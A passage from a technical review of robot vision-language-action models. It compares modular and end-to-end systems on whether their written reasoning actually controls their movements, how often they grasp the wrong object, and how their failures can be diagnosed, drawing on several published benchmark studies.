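Foutter and colleagues show that a mechanistically faithful model would pass every perfect check for consistency between its text and its path. But a model that passes may not be faithful, because it can compute its path directly from the camera image and also write a sensible description of it. For example, a robot that has only fetched the marker from one bench might write "pick up the marker" and fetch it every time because it sees that bench. Its words would match its movement perfectly, but altering the words would not change the movement.

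Taken literally, the condition is too strict for a robot arm, which has to use the image again to find the marker after naming it. For referent errors, it would be enough to require that the name determines which object the robot chooses.

Disagreement between a model's text and its plan is more informative. When the researchers added a cyclist to the road in one scene, a model wrote that it should slow down but then planned to speed up, so its words weren't controlling its speed. A model can evidently plan good paths while writing text that doesn't fit them. Training that rewarded only accurate paths reduced the average path error by about a third, but only 43% of the outputs passed all five consistency checks, as judged by Google's Gemini. When the researchers also rewarded consistency, the pass rate rose to 61%, and the path error was about 4% higher.

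### Correct text and the wrong object

*Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses "faithfulness" in another sense, to mean whether the movement achieves what the text describes. If the text sends the arm to the marker but the marker slips out of the gripper, the movement is faithful in the earlier sense, because the text controlled it, but not in this one, because the outcome doesn't match the text.

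π0 was trained to write a plan and its next step before moving. On familiar tasks, the text was correct 100% of the time, and most failures came from movements that didn't follow it. In one task, which was to put alphabet soup and butter in a basket, the text correctly specified the soup, but the arm grasped the cream cheese. As with SayCan's log, the correct text rules out a wrong plan but doesn't explain why the arm grasped the wrong object.

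Wu and colleagues reduced these failures by having the policy propose several movements for the same text. They simulated where each one would lead, asked GPT-4o whether the final image matched the text, and ran the first movement that passed. Using ten candidates instead of one raised success by 15% on new combinations of familiar tasks. The check also rejects missed grasps, so this gain doesn't measure only avoided referent errors. It does show that the same network, given the same text, could often produce a movement that worked. If one candidate takes the soup and another takes the cream cheese, the policy can at least reach the soup, although some successes may be luck. The method still failed in more than half of the trials when the camera and background changed.

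In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) steered DeepThinkVLA towards accurate statements as it wrote. The accuracy of its claims about what the gripper was holding rose from 69% to 90%, and that of its claims about the next action rose from 69% to 86%, but task success over 1,509 simulated episodes hardly changed. In one case, the researchers corrected a false claim that the robot was already grasping the cream cheese, and the arm moved much as before.

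Their method worked better on Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model. Correct reasoning rose from 76% to 90%, and collisions fell by 30% in a set of difficult scenes. Text that controls one policy may therefore have little effect on another. DeepThinkVLA's results also suggest that the text's influence varies within a single paragraph, since the arm responds to object names but apparently much less to claims about its own grip.

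### The cost of writing first

In Trinh and colleagues' experiments, DeepThinkVLA took about 1.5 seconds to write its reasoning but only 0.1 seconds to produce the movements.

Writing out reasoning before acting can also make decisions worse. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied this mostly in driving, where one task was to choose a direction. They scored it with F1, which combines precision and recall. Their strongest model scored 73.5 with no reasoning and 72.1 when it wrote its reasoning first, but writing first raised a weaker version's score from 63.7 to 68.9. Better-written reasoning also raised the strong model's score, to 73.9, so the drop isn't inevitable.

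The text clearly influenced the choice of direction. When the researchers substituted wrong reasoning, the score fell from 72.1 to 11.8. The same substitution affected a second task, plotting a path to a target, much less, with the average error rising from 1.83 to 2.00 metres. A direction is a single word that the model can copy from the text, whereas the details of a path have to come from the image. Arm movements are more like paths in this respect, which may partly explain why DeepThinkVLA tolerates altered text so well.

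The strong model did best, at 74.5, when it chose first and explained afterwards. That model had also trained on the reversed order, but a network trained on both orders also scored higher when it chose first (74.0) than when it wrote first (71.7). Lin and colleagues found a similar ranking for robot arms. On a set of 90 LIBERO tasks, OpenVLA succeeded 67.1% of the time when it wrote first and 69.2% when it acted first. Both beat the 62.0% that other researchers had reported for the model without reasoning.

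Anyone tracing errors has a reason to accept the lower score, because text that comes after a movement can't have caused it. An experimenter therefore can't test the explanation by altering the text.

### A wrong bowl and a failed grasp

If a separate component names the target, researchers can use oracle replacement again. Black and colleagues did something like this with π0.5 by having a human expert supply the subtasks. The full model did better with its own subtasks than with the expert's, which suggests that poor subtasks were not its main limitation. Planning was probably not the main limitation of Wang and colleagues' kitchen robot either, since it failed far more often in manipulation. Neither result shows how often the VLA took the wrong object after receiving a correct command.

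*FIT-MAC* (Li, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes individual failures in more detail. The system adds several components to an existing VLA. The Grounding DINO detector draws boxes around candidate objects. If the choice is unclear, a VLM receives the instruction and the numbered boxes and returns the number of one box, a confidence and a reason. The system locks onto that object and rewrites the instruction for the VLA, which still receives the full image. If the VLA stalls or heads for the wrong object, a scripted controller can take over and move the gripper to the locked object.

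In one failed run, the robot had to pick up the bowl next to the cookie box and put it on a plate. The detector found the candidate bowls, but the VLM chose the one next to a ramekin, and the robot grasped it. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to target selection, and the evidence supports them because the VLM's choice conflicts with the instruction. A better grasp would not have fixed the error. To confirm the diagnosis, an engineer could replace the VLM's number with the correct bowl's number and rerun the system.

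It is less clear that this was a goal error. It looks like one from the controller's side, because the controller competently pursued the wrong target it was given. But the VLM may have mistaken the ramekin for the cookie box, which would be a perception error, though about a landmark rather than the bowl. Or it may have recognised both landmarks and disregarded the words "next to the cookie box", which would be a goal error. The reason the VLM returned might help distinguish the two, but nobody has tested whether that text is faithful either.

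The error might even have started one step earlier, in the detector. The VLM's prompt can include a green box that marks the landmark. If that box was around the ramekin, the VLM chose correctly given its input, and the detector made the error. Li and colleagues describe the bowls in this failure but not the green box. Someone with the saved image could check where the green box was, and could then ask the VLM to point to the cookie box.

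In the other failure, the robot had to pick up the bowl next to the ramekin, and the VLM chose the right one. The gripper approached it but repeatedly failed to grasp it, so the run stalled. The recorded choice rules out target selection as the cause, and the robot never acted on another object, so this wasn't a referent error.

One run that eventually succeeded is harder to classify. The VLM locked onto the correct bowl with a confidence of 0.95, but the VLA then headed for the wrong one. The monitor detected the error, and the scripted controller took over and finished the task. FIT-MAC logs this as an execution failure because it classifies any wrong approach that way if the locked target is right. Without the intervention, the run would probably have ended in a referent error, with its cause somewhere inside the VLA. A count of FIT-MAC's "target failures" would therefore miss some cases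 where the robot went for the wrong object.

This may have happened often. Li and colleagues also ran the system with the scripted corrections turned off, so that the VLA received the rewritten instruction but moved the arm by itself. The table shows success rates on LIBERO tasks with changed instructions, with 100 runs for each version of FIT-MAC:

| VLA and suite | VLA alone | Target named, VLA moves the arm | Target named, script can take over |
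|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Object | 0% | 0% | 86% |
| π0.5, Object | 1% | 8% | 80% |
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 0% | 28% | 38% |
| π0.5, Spatial | 1% | 47% | 25% |

On the Object suite, naming the target helped little unless a script could also move the gripper to it. Some of the failures without the script may have been missed grasps, but probably not most, because both VLAs succeed at least 98% of the time on this suite when the researchers change only the objects' appearance. On the Spatial suite, the rewritten instruction helped π0.5 much more, and letting the script take over made the results worse.

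## Modular and end-to-end systems on the same tasks

Several teams have run modular and end-to-end systems on the same tasks. Most of these comparisons measured overall success, which also depends on planning and grasping, so it doesn't show on its own which design picks fewer wrong objects or which makes those errors easier to explain.

### TiPToP against π0.5

Shen and colleagues compared TiPToP, their tabletop pipeline, with π0.5-DROID, a version of π0.5 fine-tuned on 350 hours of demonstrations. Each system attempted 165 trials in 28 scenes, with the same instructions and starting arrangements.

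| Type of scene | TiPToP | π0.5-DROID |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, with no distractors | 22/40 | 27/40 |
| Distractors on the table | 27/45 | 12/45 |
| Descriptions that need interpretation, such as "the largest toy" | 26/40 | 10/40 |
| Several steps | 23/40 | 6/40 |
| All scenes | 98/165 | 55/165 |

π0.5 did slightly better when there was nothing to choose between and much worse when there was. An outside team ran 15 of the scenes, and TiPToP led there too, by 42 successes to 27 in 75 trials. Its lead was larger in the eight scenes that its own developers ran (28 to 9 in 40 trials), but those included most of the tasks with several steps, so the difference needn't reflect bias.

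π0.5 won six scenes. TiPToP never got a banana into a bin in ten attempts, because a convex hull fits a banana badly. π0.5 managed it nine times. It also won when the banana had to go on a plate of similar colour (4 to 1), and with two red cubes among distractors (5 to 1), where TiPToP couldn't retry a slipped grasp. The other three were a cube and a bowl (8 to 5), AirPods and a cup (3 to 1), and "put the marker in the tray" (5 to 3). So π0.5 can follow some descriptions that require a choice.

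The published results don't include a count of wrong objects, but it can be partly worked out from the scoring rules. In four scenes, the robot earned 50 points for each of two correct items it placed and lost 20 for placing a distractor. π0.5 succeeded in all five trials with the red cubes but averaged 92 points instead of 100. It therefore lost 40 points in total, or two penalties, so it also put a distractor on the plate in two of the five trials.

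The same arithmetic gives a minimum number of penalties for the other scenes. With the Turkish figs, TiPToP averaged 64, or 320 points over five trials, and no combination of 50s and 20s gives 320 with fewer than four penalties.

| Items to move | TiPToP: successes | TiPToP: fewest distractors placed | π0.5: successes | π0.5: fewest distractors placed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee capsules | 4/5 | 0 | 2/5 | 3 |
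| Turkish figs, not cashews | 3/5 | 4 | 2/5 | 2 |
| Cashews, not figs | 0/5 | 1 | 0/5 | 2 |
| Red cubes | 1/5 | 0 | 5/5 | 2 |

If the evaluators applied the rule exactly, TiPToP placed at least 5 wrong objects in these 20 trials and π0.5 at least 9. This is weak evidence that π0.5 made more referent errors, because both counts are minimums and TiPToP's is higher for the figs. It also shows that a success rate can hide referent errors. Some other scenes, including one with peanut butter crackers that TiPToP won 5 to 0, had no penalty for taking a distractor, so they don't allow such an estimate.

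Even a full count wouldn't show that modularity made the difference, because the systems differ in at least three other ways:

- π0.5 has an external camera as well as one on the wrist, but it doesn't get TiPToP's stereo view.
- π0.5 keeps taking in new images as it moves, whereas TiPToP works only from its first view.
- TiPToP's choice of object comes from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a different model from the one inside π0.5, with different training.

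The choice of model seems to matter a great deal. Shen and colleagues also report results on nine tasks from MolmoSpaces, a simulated benchmark, with 1,000 episodes per task. TiPToP succeeded in 46.1% of episodes and π0.5-DROID in 13.6%, but a newer VLA, WALL-OSS-0.5, reached 41.3%. MolmoBot, a VLA trained on data from the same family of simulators, beat TiPToP by 67.8% to 31.5% on a pick-and-place task involving colours, while TiPToP did better at placing one object next to another, by 38.0% to 28.7%. TiPToP also received exact distances from the simulator, which no real camera supplies. These results don't suggest that either design is inherently better at choosing objects.

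The comparison also didn't test how easily each system's failures could be diagnosed. Shen and colleagues tallied failures by cause only for TiPToP, and on other tasks. They say that tracing failures to their causes is difficult for an end-to-end policy, which is plausible given how π0.5 works, but they published no attempt to sort its 110 failures.

### A grounding test without VLAs

*From Grounding to Manipulation* (Sui, Tian and colleagues, 2025) compared VLAs with two kinds of modular system and tested grounding separately from movement. The grounding test used 30 images of tables cluttered with household objects. Two sizes of Grounding DINO, the detector in FIT-MAC, averaged 41% and 37% at finding a named object. The best multimodal language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 82%.

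Grounding DINO found an object when it was described as a "blue ball" but not when it was described as a "ball", and it missed plain metal cans. It also repeatedly labelled a screwdriver as a marker, so a widely used detector does make the workbench error.

Sui and colleagues did not run this test on any VLA. They tested VLAs only on manipulation tasks, such as putting a carrot in a pot, and they acknowledge that they didn't explore how VLAs ground ambiguous commands. Their results therefore can't show whether a VLA identifies objects better or worse than a detector. To include VLAs, which respond with movements, researchers would have to record which object the gripper goes to, as in some of the LIBERO experiments, and then run pipelines in the same scenes.

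The scores date from May 2025, and current multimodal models are several generations newer, so the 82% is a poor guide to their performance. The VLM caused few failures in TiPToP's more recent tally, but the scenes and the measure were different. The detector's scores remain relevant because engineers still use it, as Wang and colleagues did for their kitchen robot in 2026.

### Information lost between components

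One modular system in Sui and colleagues' study shows how an interface can itself cause errors. GPT-4 processed the instruction, queried Grounding DINO for likely objects and selected from the returned boxes without receiving the image. The table compares this system with GPT-4o, which did receive the image. The ranges cover scenes with few, more and many objects.

| Instruction | Boxes only | Image |
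|---|---|---|
| By function: "I need a tool to tighten the screws" | 0–5% | 82–90% |
| By attribute: "pick up the red-capped marker" | 32–52% | 70–100% |
| By position: "grasp the cup in front of the screwdriver" | 13–19% | 47–78% |

Suppose the detector correctly boxes three markers and labels each one "marker". The labels don't show which marker has the red cap, so the language model has to guess. If it guesses wrong, a reviewer who looks for the first wrong output will blame the language model, although no model could have done better with the same input. The mistake was designing an interface that leaves out colour. As with REPLAN's incomplete question about the cubes, the result isn't clearly a goal error or a perception error.

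The missing image is probably only part of the explanation. The detector may be responsible for many of the failures in the first row, since a language model hardly needs a picture to identify a screwdriver as the tool for tightening screws. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are also different models. Replacing the detector's boxes with correct ones, a test called oracle replacement, could separate these causes.

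End-to-end training avoids this kind of loss, since the whole image can influence the movement. *VLA-OS* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a system restricts that influence. It compared several designs built from the same VLM, so the comparison is better controlled than the one between TiPToP and π0.5. On LIBERO's long tasks, a version that only produced actions succeeded 66% of the time. The best version that planned and acted with one network reached 73%, and the best version with separate networks for planning and action reached 74%.

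In one design, the part that produces actions worked from the internal activity of the VLM and the planning parts, with no direct access to the images or the instruction. When this system planned in words and image locations, it succeeded 43% of the time. The version with separate networks used the same kinds of plan, but its action network also received the images and the instruction, and it succeeded 72% of the time. Gao and colleagues show a case in which both systems had the same small errors in their plans, but only the version with separate networks corrected its movement. They attribute this to the direct access, although the two designs also pass on the plan in different ways.

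If the arm can use the image to correct a bad plan, it fetches the marker more often, but its errors are harder to trace because a box around the screwdriver no longer proves that the screwdriver was the arm's target. TiPToP's arm can't correct a wrong box, so the system is more fragile, but the saved box is good evidence of the arm's target. A designer can keep some of both the reliability and the traceability by logging the plan and checking how often the arm departs from it.

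Gao and colleagues also scored planning and movement separately, supplying the correct plan when they tested movement. With plans in words, the version with separate networks planned correctly at the start of 81% of subtasks, and it completed 84% of subtasks when given the correct plan. Neither score separates wrong-object errors from other errors. The action-only version has no plan to score or replace, so they couldn't test it this way.

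### Navigation in real homes

An interface can also help by discarding information. *Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (Gervet, Chintala and colleagues, 2022) tested a wheeled robot in six unfamiliar homes, where it had to find objects such as a couch or a toilet. A modular system with learned components turned camera images into a floor map marked with object categories, and used the map to choose where to explore. It succeeded in 90% of 60 episodes. A classical system, which made the same kind of map but always went to the nearest unexplored area, succeeded in 80%, and an end-to-end policy succeeded in 23%.

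In simulation, all three scored about 80%. The researchers attribute the difference to the map, which looks much the same in simulated and real homes, whereas the camera images don't. The map leaves out textures and lighting, which protected the later parts of the system from the change.

The end-to-end policy's fall from 77% to 23% is somewhat misleading, because the two figures appear to come from different versions. The version that scored 77% in simulation failed all ten trials in a real home, and the team deployed another version that had scored only 48% in simulation. All of these versions predate current VLAs, so the 23% isn't evidence about π0.5.

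The study measured how often the robots stopped within a metre of the right kind of object, but didn't separately count stops at the wrong kind. Many of the end-to-end policy's failures weren't wrong-object errors. It often detected the goal but failed to stop near it, or collided with things and revisited the same places.

The study's findings about the causes of failure are still relevant. *Navigating to objects in the real world* (Gervet, 2023), a summary of the study, reports that the modular system failed in 19% of simulated episodes. Flaws in the simulated homes' appearance accounted for 10 of those 19 percentage points, and flaws in their physical layout for another 5. In real homes, most failures came from the depth sensor, which simulators usually treat as perfect. An engineer who relied on the simulated failures would have tried to improve object recognition, when the real robot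 needed better distance measurements. Simulated failures could also mislead engineers working on manipulation, where most of the controlled experiments on VLAs have used LIBERO's simulated tables.

### Diagnosing both kinds of system

Researchers usually classify the failures of modular and end-to-end systems by different schemes, which makes it hard to compare how well each kind of system's failures can be explained. *NovaPlan* (2026) describes a modular system and attributes each failure to the first stage whose output the next stage can't reliably use. By this rule, object tracking and depth estimation were the weakest parts. But the next stage can use a clean outline of a screwdriver even if the instruction referred to a different object, so the rule could miss a referent error altogether. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) divides the failures of end-to-end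 policies into "semantic" and "execution" failures. The semantic group includes both misunderstanding the scene and misunderstanding the task, so it can't separate perception errors from goal errors.

*Mind2Act World* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) comes closer to a direct comparison, applying one diagnostic procedure to three systems on 30 simulated tasks. GPT-6 Astra, a multimodal language model from OpenAI, worked as an agent that requests movements from a set of tools. G0.5 is a VLA, and InternW0 is a related kind of end-to-end policy that combines prediction with control. The agent had a success rate of 35%, against 9% for InternW0 and 6% for G0.5, but it also had a motion planner and four times as much simulated time, and the simulation paused while the model computed its responses.

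The procedure classifies each failure by its first unrecoverable error, using 21 codes. There are separate codes for misrecognising an object, colour or reading, for misunderstanding the goal, and for insufficient evidence. These are close to the distinctions needed for referent errors, although the failure gets a separate memory code if a robot takes the wrong object because it forgot an earlier order. The procedure first applies fixed rules to the simulator's records. A language model then classifies the remaining cases from the video and the history of actions or tool requests, and people decide the cases it flags as uncertain.

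| System | Failures | Settled by rules | Perception or reasoning errors, rule-settled failures | Perception or reasoning errors, all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G0.5 | 8,470 | 38% | 45% | 28% |
| InternW0 | 8,220 | 34% | 53% | 33% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 589 | 22% | 28% | 30% |

The rules settled a larger share of the end-to-end policies' failures than of the agent's, even though the agent's tool requests are readable. This is probably because the rules use the simulator's record of events, which is available whatever the robot's design. The percentages therefore reflect how well the benchmark records what happened, and are only weak evidence of how transparent each system is.

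The last two columns differ greatly for the end-to-end policies but hardly at all for the agent. Huang and colleagues explain that a misremembered item is easier to detect in the simulator's records than a motor fault is in a video. The rules and the judge also handled different failures, so the difference doesn't prove that either was wrong. Still, anyone who relied on the rules alone would have overestimated how often the end-to-end policies misperceived or misunderstood something.

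In one task, the robot must press whichever button lights up. Of G0.5's 190 failures, the procedure attributed 90 to misreading the light and 88 to not changing the response after the light changed. The judge has to infer a lot to make this distinction, because a policy that misread the new light could press the same button at the same moment as one that read it correctly but didn't change its response. G0.5 produces no request or description that would help the judge tell them apart.

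Huang and colleagues say that their classification is not a causal test. Their totals show which layer settled each failure, but not how often the verdicts were right. Wang and colleagues tested how consistent their reviewers were, but only on a robot that combined a planner with a VLA, so their result can't be used to compare the two designs either.

Huang and colleagues plan to add a form of oracle replacement. In one version, the system would receive the facts it should have remembered or inferred. In another, it could call scripted skills for the movements. This should give better evidence about causes, but it will be harder to arrange for a policy like G0.5. An engineer can add a fact to an agent's prompt and check whether the agent's next request uses it. G0.5 would have to receive the fact through its images or instruction, and it might fail to use the fact for the same unknown reason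 it failed before.
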